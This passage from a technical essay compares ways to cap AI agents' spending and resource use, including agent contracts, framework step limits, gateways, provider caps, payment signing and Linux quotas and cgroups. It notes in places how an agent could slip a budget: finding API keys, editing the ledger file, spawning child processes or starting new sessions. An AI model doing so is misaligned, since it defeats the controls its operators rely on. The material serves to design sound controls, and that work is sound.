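TokenOps lets all the agents in a run draw on one total. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, instead give each agent its own share, as part of a written specification of its task. A contract has seven parts, *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ). For the purchasing agent, they might be:

- *I*, the input it accepts: a shopping list with quantities.
- *O*, the output it must produce and its minimum quality: a confirmation for each order.
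- *S*, the skills and tools it may use: shop search and checkout, but not email.
- *R*, a ceiling for each resource: 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls and $500.
- *T*, a start time and a duration: one hour from 9:00.
- Φ, weighted conditions for success: paper and toner each count for half, and the agent needs both.
- Ψ, the events that end the contract whether or not it has succeeded: a resource runs out, the hour ends, someone cancels, or an error makes it impossible to continue.

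A contract starts as a draft. When the resources it needs are available, the system reserves them and the contract becomes active. It then ends in exactly one of four states. It is fulfilled if the agent meets the success criteria in time and within budget, violated if a resource reaches its limit first, expired if time runs out, and terminated if someone cancels it. The system releases any unused resources when the contract reaches one of these states.

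The definitions leave the boundary between the states unclear. Ye and Tan allow an agent to use its whole budget, but their rule for ending a contract treats reaching the budget as a violation. If a $50 purchase completes the shopping list and brings the total to exactly $500, the contract meets the conditions for two different endings.

When an agent delegates work, it issues contracts to its sub-agents under a conservation rule. If the parent has a budget *B* and gives its sub-agents budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, then:

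> *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*

The same rule applies when a sub-agent delegates further. However long the chain, the budgets at the bottom can't add up to more than the original, provided each agent also sets aside enough for its own work.

Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected token use. A parent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give three sub-agents 30,000 each. If one finishes after using 18,000, its remaining 12,000 go back to the parent's pool, which then holds 22,000 for agents that need more. The parent can also divide the budget according to how hard it expects each subtask to be, or let the sub-agents request amounts.

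The conservation rule limits what a parent hands out, but sub-agents can still use more than they receive. Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics with three agents that gathered material, analysed it and wrote a report, under a combined budget of at most 100,000 tokens. They found no violations, as expected when code checks the sum before issuing the budgets. The result therefore confirms that the code works but is little evidence about the agents.

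In one of the 50 trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. A reserve of 15% of the combined budget would not have covered the 16,000-token overrun.

These overruns can happen because the monitor counts tokens only after each model call returns. It can refuse the next call but can't stop the current one partway, a limitation Ye and Tan acknowledge, so the size of the overrun depends on the size of the last call. In a separate test in *Token Budgets* that forced an agent through several retries, Agent Contracts recorded no overrun.

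### What the coding experiment can show

Ye and Tan found their largest saving on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and a second ran it against tests and either approved it or sent it back. With a contract, the pair had a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular updates on what they had used. Without one, they had no token limit, up to six rounds and no information about resources.

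Average token use fell by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% (42 of 70) to 52.9% (37 of 70). This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but the contract may still have reduced the share solved, because 70 problems are too few to reliably detect a loss of a few percentage points.

The experiment changed the prompts, the token cap and the number of rounds together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the cap. The published variance implies that every contracted run finished well below the cap, so the cap never stopped one. Token use in those runs averaged 3,461 with a variance of 10.1 million, and a single run of 50,000 tokens would have added about 31 million to that variance on its own.

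The savings must have come from the other changes. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, more than twice the average, so a few very long runs probably accounted for much of the total. The limit of three rounds would have cut those short. But the number of model calls per problem only halved, from 9.0 to 4.5, so the average call also used about 80% fewer tokens. Budget prompts may have made the agents more concise, and stopping earlier avoids the later rounds, when there is more text to read.

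A smaller experiment offers some evidence that limits can help an agent finish. In 24 crisis-communication tasks, agents under contracts that set quality thresholds and limited the number of rounds used 23% fewer tokens than agents without contracts, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything, while the agent with a contract completed the same task.

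### Step limits in common frameworks

Many developers already have a simpler control, because the frameworks they build on (libraries that supply a ready-made harness) can stop an agent after a set number of steps. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks and found iteration limits and timeouts in all of them, but no cost budgets. CrewAI's *Agents* describes a default limit of 20 iterations, after which the agent must give its best answer. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a maximum number of turns and an option for the developer to supply a final message to return instead of an error.

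Step limits are useful against endless loops, but the number of tokens used per step varies. Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens of tool results to the context, and the model reads the whole context again at every step. Over 20 steps, it reads 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1.05 million tokens. If each step adds only 500, the total is 105,000. The same limit allows a tenfold difference in usage. Raising it to 40 steps would almost quadruple the total in either case.

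A step can also contain many actions. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, limits a run to 25 "super-steps" by default, each of which can include several parallel operations. *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post by the developer nirgi on LangChain's forum, describes a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. A reply said that a batch of parallel tool calls counts as one super-step. If each tool call had been a $90 purchase, the agent could have spent $5,400 without reaching the limit.

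The reply also showed how the number of model calls allowed depends on the program's design. A basic agent can call the model 25 times within 50 super-steps, but adding one processing stage before each model call and another after it reduces this to 12. Adding only a logging stage before each call would reduce it to 16, which the developer may not have intended. LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* avoids this problem by counting model calls directly, within one run or across several, though it doesn't count their cost.

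Some frameworks now count tokens or dollars. Strands Agents can limit turns and tokens, but it checks its output-token limit between turns, so one long response can exceed it. Pydantic lets developers combine budgets, such as $5 for a run and $100 for a day across all runs. Once recorded spending reaches a budget, the harness refuses the next request. But Pydantic warns that the request that takes spending past the budget still completes, and that simultaneous runs can each pass the check before any records its cost.

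The dollar limit in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents on its Claude models, relies on cost estimates that can be wrong after a price change, because the library uses a price list that comes with the software. The limit also applies separately to each call to the library, which may include many model requests. If a program resumes the same session ten times with a limit of $5 each time, it can spend about $50. The session's reported total includes the earlier spending, but that spending doesn't count toward the limit.

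### Code that runs beside the agent

The main objection to all these systems is that the agent may be able to get around them. An agent that can run commands on the same machine as its harness might find the API key and call the provider directly, or change the file that holds the ledger. The count would then fail Anderson's requirements of complete coverage and tamper-proofing. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an overview of another Microsoft product, notes that the toolkit enforces its rules in a layer of Python code, not in the operating system's kernel.

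Developers' mistakes can have the same effect without any attempt at evasion. A developer may add a paid tool and forget to wrap it. In Pydantic's framework, a sub-agent shares its parent's limit only if the developer passes it the parent's usage record. Otherwise, the sub-agent gets its own count. The framework's request limit also misses some traffic, because it counts one request per step of the agent's loop and ignores retries by the provider's own software.

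A harness may also have the run's history and not use it. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the governance toolkit does not connect individually allowed actions that together form a malicious workflow. For instance, the toolkit can block a forbidden deletion but not a harmful sequence of permitted steps.

Supporters of counting in the harness can reply that most of this depends on how a company sets the harness up. An agent stuck in a loop isn't trying to get around the limit, so even a wrapper in the same process will usually stop it. For agents that run their own code, the company can put that code in a separate container, as the toolkit's documentation recommends, and keep the API keys and the ledger outside it. A script that makes 500 paid calls then has to send them through the harness, because it has no key. This setup protects the count from the agent,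 but a developer can still misconfigure it.

The provider can also run the harness, as Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes for agents that the company hosts. A customer sets a dollar budget when creating a session, and all the session's threads (agents working in parallel) share it. The platform checks the total before each model request and pauses every thread once spending reaches the budget. The session keeps its history and files, and continues if the customer raises the budget. Requests already in progress still finish, so spending can exceed the budget by as much as one request per thread. For example, a session with a 50-cent budget might end at 53 cents.

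The agent's code can't reach the hosted count, but that count includes only what Anthropic charges for: model tokens, web searches at $10 per thousand, and running time at eight cents an hour. If the purchasing agent ran there with a $500 session budget, the platform would not count its $90 orders for paper. The company would need to count those in its own checkout tool or have the card issuer refuse the sixth payment.

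## The case for counting at the gateway, the provider or the payer

A budget enforced in the harness works only if the team that built the harness coded it correctly. If a company has thirty teams running agents, someone has to check thirty pieces of budget code, and if one team forgets to wrap a paid tool, calls to that tool go uncounted. The company could instead count at a point that all teams' traffic must pass through, such as a gateway, the model provider's billing system or the service that signs payments. People who favour this want a limit to hold however the agent behaves, so they put the count where the agent can't see, edit or skip it.

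AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains the reasoning in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. A language model's output changes nothing until another program carries it out, so a check at that point works even if the model is mistaken or following instructions planted in a web page. AWS concedes that checks in agent and tool code are more robust than prompts, but argues that they are hard to audit when each team writes its own.

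Hiding the count matters less than protecting it, since an agent plans better if it can read the balance.

### Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and running agents, has a gateway that carries agents' calls to tools, models and other agents. A policy engine attached to the gateway allows or refuses each tool call. The engine became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules were written in Cedar, which evaluates one request at a time and so can't limit a total, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains.

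In August 2026, AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced temporal policies, which are rules that take the agent's earlier actions into account. Companies write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that also accepts every existing Cedar policy.

The policy engine keeps a history for each session, meaning a group of requests that carry the same identifier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event in that history:

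- The engine records a request event for each authorised request, with the inputs the agent supplied, such as the amount of a purchase.
- It records a response event when the tool succeeds, with both the inputs and the tool's output.
- It records an error event when a policy refuses the request or the tool fails.

A policy can search these events in four ways:

- "Formerly within" tests whether a matching event happened during a set period. A company could allow a purchase only if a manager had approved the same item in the past hour.
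- "Since within" tests whether a condition has held ever since some event. If a purchase requires that no other purchase has completed since the last approval, each approval works only once.
- "Count" gives the number of matching events, so a policy can refuse a fourth transfer within five minutes.
- "Sum" adds up a number from the matching events, which is what a budget needs.

The engine refuses every call unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. So if a developer adds a tool to the gateway but forgets to write a policy for it, the tool doesn't work.

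According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, one engine can hold up to 25 temporal policies, each policy can use up to three of these operators, and a condition can look back at most 24 hours. A company can also run a policy in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them.

### A $500 limit in Dogwood

One of AWS's examples is a cumulative budget for bank transfers. With the purchasing agent's figures, the policy would read as follows in plain words:

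> Forbid a purchase if this session's purchase requests over the past 24 hours, including this one, total $500 or more.

The company also needs a rule that permits purchases, because the engine refuses requests by default. On Monday, the first five $90 requests bring the sum to $450, and the engine allows them all. The sixth would bring it to $540, so the engine refuses it.

Suppose the agent then tries to buy something for $50. AWS says the engine records request events for authorised requests, so the earlier refused request shouldn't count, and the total comes to exactly $500. The engine refuses this purchase too, although the rule *S* + *c* ≤ *B* would allow it, because AWS's example forbids a total that reaches the threshold. A company that wants its agent to be able to spend the whole $500 has to write "more than $500" instead.

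The policy adds up the amounts in the agent's requests, which may differ from what the shops charge. If the checkout tool adds $8 for delivery to a $90 order, the policy still counts $90. If the purchase fails because the shop has no paper, the policy counts $90 that the company never spent.

Counting only completed purchases would keep failed ones from using up the budget, but it would let simultaneous purchases exceed the cap. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap. None has produced a response yet, so a policy that sums responses gets a total of zero and allows all three. Changing one word in the policy, so that it sums requests instead, makes it refuse the third transfer.

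The 24-hour window runs back from the current request, which prevents a caller from using up one day's limit just before midnight and the next day's just after. But 24 hours is also the maximum, which rules out a monthly budget, and AWS still lists calendar-based periods as a planned feature. The sum also covers only one session, so the caller can reset it by starting another.

Adding history also makes policies harder to check. AWS chose Cedar partly because software can analyse a set of Cedar policies mathematically and detect, for instance, a rule that can never permit anything or two rules that conflict. Temporal conditions don't support this analysis, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A person can test a single budget by hand, since it involves one sum and one comparison, but losing the analysis matters more for a company with 25 temporal policies that affect one another.

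Dogwood is free to download, but the published interpreter is for testing, not production. A company that wants to run the language on its own has to supply trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, which amounts to building the ledger.

### Requests, tokens and connections

The August release also added rate limits to the AgentCore gateway. They cap requests per second or minute, tokens per minute, and connections, which are requests in progress at the same time. AWS argues that a company needs all three limits because agents run up costs in different ways. A retry loop produces many requests, a task that needs a lot of reasoning uses many tokens, and a long research session can hold a connection open with little traffic.

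AWS's *Rate limit metrics* gives an example with limits of 300 requests and 50,000 tokens a minute. A model call that used 60,000 tokens would count as only one request but would exceed the token limit. A call that streams a short answer for 100 seconds uses little of either limit but occupies a connection the entire time.

The token limit is the least exact because the gateway can't measure an answer before it is generated. The gateway estimates the input tokens, deducts them in advance and records the true total when the response is complete. Suppose ten calls arrive together under the limit of 50,000 tokens, each with 2,000 input tokens and a 20,000-token answer. The gateway deducts 20,000 tokens, lets all ten calls through and then records 220,000.

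A company can apply these limits to a tool, a model, a user or a combination. In AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, one group of users shares 100 requests a minute, and each member can make at most 20. A request has to satisfy every limit that applies to it, so one user's runaway agent can use at most a fifth of the group's allowance.

AWS advertises cost ceilings that hold "regardless of agent behavior", but the longest period these limits cover is a minute, so they can't cap total cost. If the limiter is unavailable, the gateway lets requests through by default. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary.

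### Limits in dollars

Neither AgentCore control caps a company's monthly spending on models, because one sums the inputs of tool calls and the other limits tokens per minute. Cloudflare's spend limits cap this spending for traffic through its gateway. After each request, the gateway calculates the cost from the tokens used and the model's price, and adds it to a running total for a fixed or rolling period. Before each request, it checks all the customer's rules and blocks the request if any budget has run out.

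A customer can write up to 20 rules per gateway, and each can apply to a provider, a model or a label that the customer's software attaches to its requests. A rule can also give each value of a label its own budget, so if the label names the agent, one rule can give each of 50 agents $20 a day. Together they could still spend $1,000 a day, so the customer might add a rule without a label that caps their combined spending at $500.

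The gateway compares the budget with the spending it has already recorded, without adding the cost of the new request. A request that arrives with ten cents left in the budget goes through even if it costs two dollars, and Cloudflare acknowledges that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit. The costs are estimates, and the limits apply only to models with known prices.

Anthropic offers a gateway that companies run themselves, mainly for developers who use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the gateway forwards everyone's requests under one shared credential, so the provider's bill doesn't separate usage by developer, and the gateway has to track it. The gateway also counts usage in two cases where it would otherwise be missed. If it can't identify a model, it prices the usage at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If a developer's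 program breaks off a response before the final usage figures arrive, the gateway estimates the cost from the text it has already sent, at about four characters per token.

These caps can allow more spending than their wording suggests. A cap on a group applies to each member separately, so a cap of $100 a day on a group of 30 contractors allows $3,000 a day in total. If the gateway's database doesn't respond within two seconds, requests go through uncounted unless the company has chosen to refuse them.

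### Which provider limits stop requests

A model provider can count everything it bills to an account, including calls that bypass the company's gateway, but it does not necessarily refuse requests that exceed a budget. OpenAI's practice has changed over time. In May 2024, Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the label on OpenAI's new monthly cap for projects, which said that requests beyond it would "be rejected". Users later complained in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that a project's budget was no longer a hard cap. One of them guessed that OpenAI had dropped the hard limit because its usage data arrived late.

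OpenAI introduced hard spend limits for organisations and projects on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. A customer has to switch on enforcement. *Spend limits* explains that a spend alert, by contrast, sends a notification while requests continue. An error code in *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* indicates that single API keys can also have a monthly hard limit. Enforcement lags slightly behind usage, and OpenAI says that spending can "slightly exceed" the limit. A forum user replying to *Track usage and spend by API key* put the excess at 10–20%, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't support that figure.

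Anthropic blocks requests once spending reaches a limit set by either the company or the customer. The company assigns most customers to a tier with a monthly cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, and customers can set lower limits for the whole organisation or for a workspace, a subdivision of the account. A limit on the default workspace can miss some usage, including sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts, but the organisation's limit covers those sessions.

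The controls described so far compare as follows.

| Control | At the limit | Period | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification | Month | Requests continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Refuses requests | Month | Slight overrun while the limit takes effect |
| Anthropic tier cap | Refuses requests | Month | Covers only Anthropic's charges |
| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Refuses requests | Month | Default workspace limit can miss some usage |
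| Cloudflare spend limit | Refuses requests or uses a cheaper model | Customer's choice | Simultaneous requests can exceed it |
| AWS gateway token limit | Refuses requests | Minute | Records actual usage after the response |
| AWS temporal policy | Refuses the tool call | Up to 24 hours | Covers one session |

The providers' monthly caps are best suited to limiting the damage from a disaster. A company that can afford $500 a day might set a monthly limit of $15,000, and a faulty agent could spend all of it on the first day. Prepaid credit can also cap spending, but only if automatic top-ups are off. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists an exhausted balance as a separate reason for refusing requests.

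### Keeping the signing key from the agent

Model providers don't bill for printer paper. To limit purchases, a company can place the count with whoever releases the money.

Fireblocks, which holds digital currency for businesses, describes such an arrangement for agents that pay over x402, a protocol that lets software buy access to online services. A payment in digital currency is valid only if signed with a secret key, which the agent never has. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks applies the company's rules before signing. The rules can cap each payment, cap the total per hour or day, restrict the recipients and require a person's approval above some amount. The agent's own software has no spending limit. It can check that the account holds enough money before it asks for a signature, but Fireblocks tells customers not to treat that check as a limit.

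Suppose the office's suppliers accept USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and the company puts 500 USDC into an account reserved for the purchasing agent. After five $90 payments, $50 is left, which is too little for a sixth. The account can't pay out more than it contains, even if the agent collects six signatures before any payment goes through or an attacker takes over the computer the agent runs on.

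Topping up the account weakens that ceiling. If the agent has spent $450 by noon and the company refills the account to $500, the agent can spend $950 that day. Fireblocks therefore recommends small balances, scheduled refills and a separate spending cap for each period. It also recommends that two people approve any change to the rules, so that nobody can raise an agent's limit alone.

A spending limit doesn't prevent bad payments. These transfers are irreversible, so if the agent pays the wrong supplier and the rules allow that supplier, the company can lose up to the full $500.

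### Identifying the run and covering every route

Supporters of the harness object that a gateway can't tell which calls belong to the same run. The usual answer is to label the calls. Cloudflare lets the customer attach a label to each request, and if that label names the run, each run can have its own budget. Once a gateway has a temporal policy, AWS rejects any request without a session identifier.

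These labels come from the program that the limit is supposed to control. AWS says its per-session limits are not a security control against a determined caller, and recommends them for "a cooperative session". This matters less if the harness attaches the label and the agent's code runs in a separate container, because the agent then can't change its own label. The run's budget depends on the harness again, but much less than before, because the gateway keeps the total. If a developer makes a mistake with the labels, a cost might be counted under the wrong run, but a limit on all traffic, which needs no labels, would still include it.

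Labels can also get lost when agents call other services. AgentCore passes along a token that links each call to its session, but if a request goes through a component the customer runs, that component has to forward the token. The link doesn't extend to other AWS accounts or regions. Similarly, a user's limits apply when an agent calls the gateway under that user's identity, but not when the agent uses its own. AWS advises customers to set a separate limit for the second case.

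The other objection is that some traffic never reaches the gateway. AWS limits its claim to tool calls routed through the gateway, so its temporal policies wouldn't apply to purchases made in a web browser with the company's card. The best remedy is to keep the credentials at the checkpoint, because a gateway is easier to bypass when the keys are in the agent's environment. An agent that goes around Anthropic's gateway has no key to call the model with, unless someone has given it another, and an agent that goes around Fireblocks can't sign a payment from the account.

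The provider's and payer's caps also apply even if the harness does nothing to enforce them, but a company that wants to limit the total cost of an order still has to combine their separate counts while the agent is working.

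## The case for operating-system quotas

An agent can use up a shared machine's resources without sending anything through a gateway. Suppose the purchasing agent runs a script to compare prices, and the script takes so much memory that three other agents on the same computer crash. The model provider and the card issuer have no record of that memory use, but the operating system does, because programs get memory, processor time and disk space only through its kernel.

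The case for operating-system quotas is that operating systems have divided these resources among faulty and hostile programs for decades, and an agent is another such program. The kernel also meets two of Anderson's three requirements better than a harness does, because every request for memory goes through it and an ordinary program can't write to its counters. It does worse on the third, that the mechanism be small enough to verify, because a modern kernel is far larger than the mainframe system Anderson judged too big.

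### Disk quotas

*Disc Quotas in a UNIX Environment* (Elz, 1983) describes a system that gave each user a soft and a hard limit on disk space. The kernel allocated no space beyond the hard limit. Users could exceed the soft limit to finish their current work, but they got a warning each time they logged in while over it. Typically after three such logins in a row, the system treated the soft limit as a hard one until the user deleted enough files and logged in again.

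An agent that runs for a week might log in only once, so a count of logins would hardly restrain it. Later systems use a grace period, a set time for which usage may stay above the soft limit. With a soft limit of 10 GB, a hard limit of 12 GB and a grace period of seven days, an agent that reaches 11 GB on Monday can keep adding data, up to 12 GB, until the following Monday. After that, the kernel refuses new data until usage falls below 10 GB. University of Oregon's *UNIX filesystem quotas*, a set of course notes, says the check must run inside the kernel to be effective and slightly slows many file operations. Administrators can also set a quota for a group of users, as Red Hat's *Disk Quotas* shows, so a company could give each agent its own account and cap their combined usage.

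### Limits on a single process

Unix systems can also limit a single running program, called a process. Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* (2025) documents a limit on processor time, again with a soft and a hard value. If these are 50 and 60 seconds, the kernel sends the process a signal at 50 seconds, and by default the signal ends the process. If the program catches the signal and continues, the kernel repeats it every second and kills the process at 60. This gives the program ten more seconds of processor time to save its work. The soft limit offers little protection against the program itself, because a process can generally raise its own soft limit, as GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage* explains. Only an administrator can raise the hard limit.

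This limit is a cumulative budget, since a process can't recover processor time it has used. Its weakness is that it counts each process separately. A child process inherits its parent's limits, but its count of processor time starts at zero, according to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*.

Suppose the agent's program uses 40 seconds and starts 14 children that use 40 seconds each. Together they use 15 × 40 = 600 seconds, ten times the hard limit, and no process receives a warning. In general, *n* processes with a limit of *L* seconds each can together use *n* × *L* seconds. A separate limit caps how many processes a user can have at once, but it doesn't bound *n*, because the agent can run its children one after another.

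A coding agent's harness normally starts a new process for every command, so each test run gets a fresh 60 seconds even if the agent isn't trying to evade the limit.

### Charging the whole group

*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes Linux control groups, or cgroups, as a tree. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and a child process starts in its parent's group. A group can contain other groups, and a limit on the outer group applies to everything inside it. A company can therefore let an agent sort its own processes into subgroups without letting it escape the outer limit. To move a process out, the agent would need write access to a group further up the tree, which the company doesn't grant.

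The kernel keeps one count of processor time for a group and all its subgroups. In the example above, that count is 600 seconds, no matter how many children the agent started.

But the kernel reports this total without limiting it. The Linux kernel documentation's current manual, *Control Group v2*, describes the limit on processor use as a rate, such as 50 milliseconds in every 100, or half a processor. A group held to that rate for a day can still use 43,200 seconds of processor time. To cap the total at 60 seconds, the company needs a supervisor, a separate program that reads the count and stops the group when the total reaches 60. The kernel provides two switches for stopping a group, one that freezes every process in it and one that kills them all, including any that the agent starts in the meantime.

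The rate limit helps the supervisor enforce the budget more accurately. If 14 child processes run at full speed and the supervisor checks once a second, the group can overshoot its budget by about 14 seconds of processor time. If the rate limit holds the group to half a processor, it can overshoot by about half a second.

The kernel limits how much memory a group of processes can hold. If the group exceeds a soft threshold, the kernel slows its processes and tries to reclaim memory from them. If the group reaches the hard limit and the kernel can't reclaim enough, the kernel kills one of its processes, or all of them if the administrator has chosen that setting.

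The limits on subgroups may add up to more than the limit on their parent. For example, three sub-agents could each have a 4 GB limit inside a group limited to 8 GB. The conservation rule in Agent Contracts would forbid this arrangement, but it is reasonable for memory because the three rarely need their full share at the same moment, and the parent's limit still applies if they do.

### Resources that come back

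Memory returns to the pool when a program releases it, and disk space returns when a user deletes a file. An agent with a 10 GB disk quota can download a 1 GB file, process it and delete it a hundred times, writing 100 GB in total without holding more than 1 GB at once. But an agent can't recover money or calls once it has used them. After five $90 purchases, it has spent $450, and discarding what it bought doesn't restore any of its budget.

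Most operating-system quotas are for resources that come back.

| Mechanism | What it limits | Can the agent use the same amount again? | Whose use counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk quota | Space or files held at once | Yes, after deleting files | A user or group of users |
| Process limit on processor time | Total seconds | No | One process |
| Control group, memory | Memory held at once | Yes, after releasing it | The group and its subgroups |
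| Control group, processor rate | Time per period | Yes, in the next period | The group and its subgroups |
| Control group, processor count | Nothing, unless a supervisor acts on it | No | The group and its subgroups |

None of these mechanisms enforces a total for a whole run by itself. The per-process limit enforces a total, but the count starts again from zero in each child process. The control group tracks the total for the whole run and relies on another program to enforce a limit on it.

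### How much memory coding agents use

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents demand from an operating system. They recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on software tasks, 111 with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a subset of the same tasks. Each run had its own container (a closed-off environment for programs) with no resource limits.

Memory limited how many agents could share a machine far more than processor time did. The agent's own program needed a steady 185 MB, approximately, while test runs and software installations pushed usage to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB.

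A fixed container limit suits this pattern badly. If every agent gets 4 GB, a machine with 128 GB can hold only 32, and most of that memory is idle most of the time. If the limit is near the average, the kernel kills the agent during its first large test. Past runs don't help much in choosing a limit between the two, because peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks and had almost no correlation with the number of conversation rounds.

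Killing a container destroyed the model's context, which existed only inside it. A restart also repeats the setup, which took 31% to 48% of total task time, and the new attempt may go differently. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. Whether an agent's context can be saved or moved depends on the harness. Zheng and colleagues say it can't be, but the sessions that Anthropic hosts keep their history when they pause at a budget.

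In the recordings, a rule that halted an agent the third time it repeated a command would have interrupted nearly every task. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent issued the same test command at least three times in consecutive shell commands, and in one case 56 times. Much of this may be ordinary work, since programmers also rerun a test after each change. But some tests didn't release their memory, and up to 502 MB accumulated as they were repeated, so a memory limit that was adequate for the first test could be too low by the fifth.

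### Slowing a command instead of killing it

The controller that Zheng and colleagues built, also called AgentCgroup, applies limits to single commands:

1. A wrapper intercepts each shell command and puts it in a temporary control group inside the agent's group.
2. The agent can declare beforehand whether the command will need a lot of memory or a little, and the wrapper sets the command's soft limit accordingly.
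3. When memory runs short, code inside the kernel delays the command's requests for more. If that isn't enough, it freezes the command.
4. If the command fails anyway, the wrapper adds a message to its output with the peak memory and a suggestion to attempt less. The model reads this with the rest of the result and can run a smaller test.

Separate groups let the kernel slow a test run without slowing the program that holds the model's context. The kernel manual discourages moving processes between groups to change their limits, partly because memory a process already holds stays charged to its old group. AgentCgroup largely avoids that problem by moving each command when it starts.

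Placing the code in the kernel makes it respond faster. An ordinary supervisor takes tens of milliseconds to respond. That is short compared with a burst of one or two seconds, but at 3 GB a second, the fastest growth in the recordings, memory would rise by 150 MB in 50 milliseconds.

To test the controller, the researchers replayed the memory use of three recorded sessions at 50 times normal speed. The sessions, one high-priority and two low-priority, needed about 1,233 MB in total. With 1,100 MB available, the kernel on its own killed one of the low-priority sessions. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer.

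A second test, with 1,300 MB, measured how long the high-priority session waited for memory. The 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, fell by 29%, from 71 to 50 milliseconds. This is a clear improvement in sharing, though it comes from three recordings. The test provides no evidence about the declarations and messages in steps 2 and 4, because the agent in a recording can't change its plan in response to a message.

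### Charging an agent's ancestors

Control groups count what the machine supplies. *Agent libOS* applies the same tree structure to things a kernel doesn't count, including model calls, tool calls and tokens. It treats each agent as a process with its own identity, and an agent that starts a sub-agent becomes its parent. Every charge goes to the agent that acts and to each of its ancestors. If *p* is the acting agent and *c* the cost, the budget rule from the first section becomes:

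> The system allows the action only if *S*ₐ + *c* ≤ *B*ₐ for *a* = *p* and for every ancestor *a* of *p*. If the action goes ahead, the system adds *c* to each of those *S*ₐ totals.

Suppose the purchasing agent has 100 model calls for the whole run and starts a research agent with a limit of 40. The research agent starts sub-agents with limits of 20 each to check different shops. After two of them have used all their calls, the research agent's total is 40. A third sub-agent's first call would bring that total to 41, so the check blocks it. The purchasing agent's total is also 40, which leaves 60 calls for other work. Under the per-process limit on processor time, the third sub-agent and any later ones would each have had a full allowance.

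Copying an agent could also duplicate its budget. When Agent libOS starts a new agent from an agent's saved state, it reserves the copy's budget from what the current parent has left.

In Agent libOS, an action needs permission as well as enough budget, along with any approval that the company's policy requires. Permission comes from a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. If the purchasing agent has 60 calls left but no capability for email, it can't send an email, even with a manager's approval. Nor can it send one if it has the capability but no calls left. Because budgets and permissions are separate, a company can raise a budget when a task runs long without giving the agent new permissions.

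An agent in this system can write its own tools, and their code has to request every resource through the same checks. A script that makes 500 calls through such a tool therefore uses up 500 calls, not one.

Unlike the earlier mechanisms, Agent libOS runs inside an ordinary Python program and relies on the real operating system for isolation. It can charge a shell command's running time, processor time and peak memory to a budget, but it can't detect what the command does outside its checks, such as calling a paid service directly. It also counts a model call once even if the software has to resend it. In tests with a real model, it recorded 189 calls and 195 attempts to reach the provider. Its documentation warns that the counters don't represent the provider's bill or money spent. The published results mainly concern permissions, crash recovery and task success, so they provide little evidence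 of how well it enforces budgets.

A company could use both layers. Agent libOS would count calls, and a control group would limit the memory and processor time of the program that Agent libOS runs in.

### What a kernel cannot price

The analogy between agents and other programs fails when the scarce resource is on someone else's computer. The kernel has exact records of processes, memory and bytes sent, but it usually can't tell an order for one pack of paper from an order for 100, because the messages are almost the same size and are encrypted before they reach it. Similarly, the kernel can count the files an agent deletes on its own disk, but a single message to a remote database might delete 10,000 customer records.

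An agent can use the least local processor time when it is spending the most money. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded, waiting for the model took 40% to 45% of the time. Haiku ran on the provider's machines, and the agent's container used an average of 13.2% of one processor core. If a model call takes 10 milliseconds of local processor time and costs five cents, a budget of 60 seconds of processor time allows 6,000 calls, or $300. The same budget would stop a harmless test that needs two minutes.

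A control group is also limited to one machine. If the agent rents a server from a cloud provider and starts a job there, the job's processes belong to no group on the company's computer.

Giving the kernel more information would address part of this. Governed MCP, the agent operating system with a checkpoint in its kernel, can inspect tool calls before they leave. But to enforce a budget in dollars, such a kernel would also need current prices for every paid service and a way to get the final cost of each call. That adds code to the component Anderson wanted to keep small, and the seller or the card issuer already has the final cost.

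For a monetary budget, the kernel is more useful for preventing the agent from bypassing the limit. It can stop the agent's processes from reading the ledger file or payment credentials, and it can block network connections to anything except the gateway.

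## The case for putting the budget into the authority the agent holds

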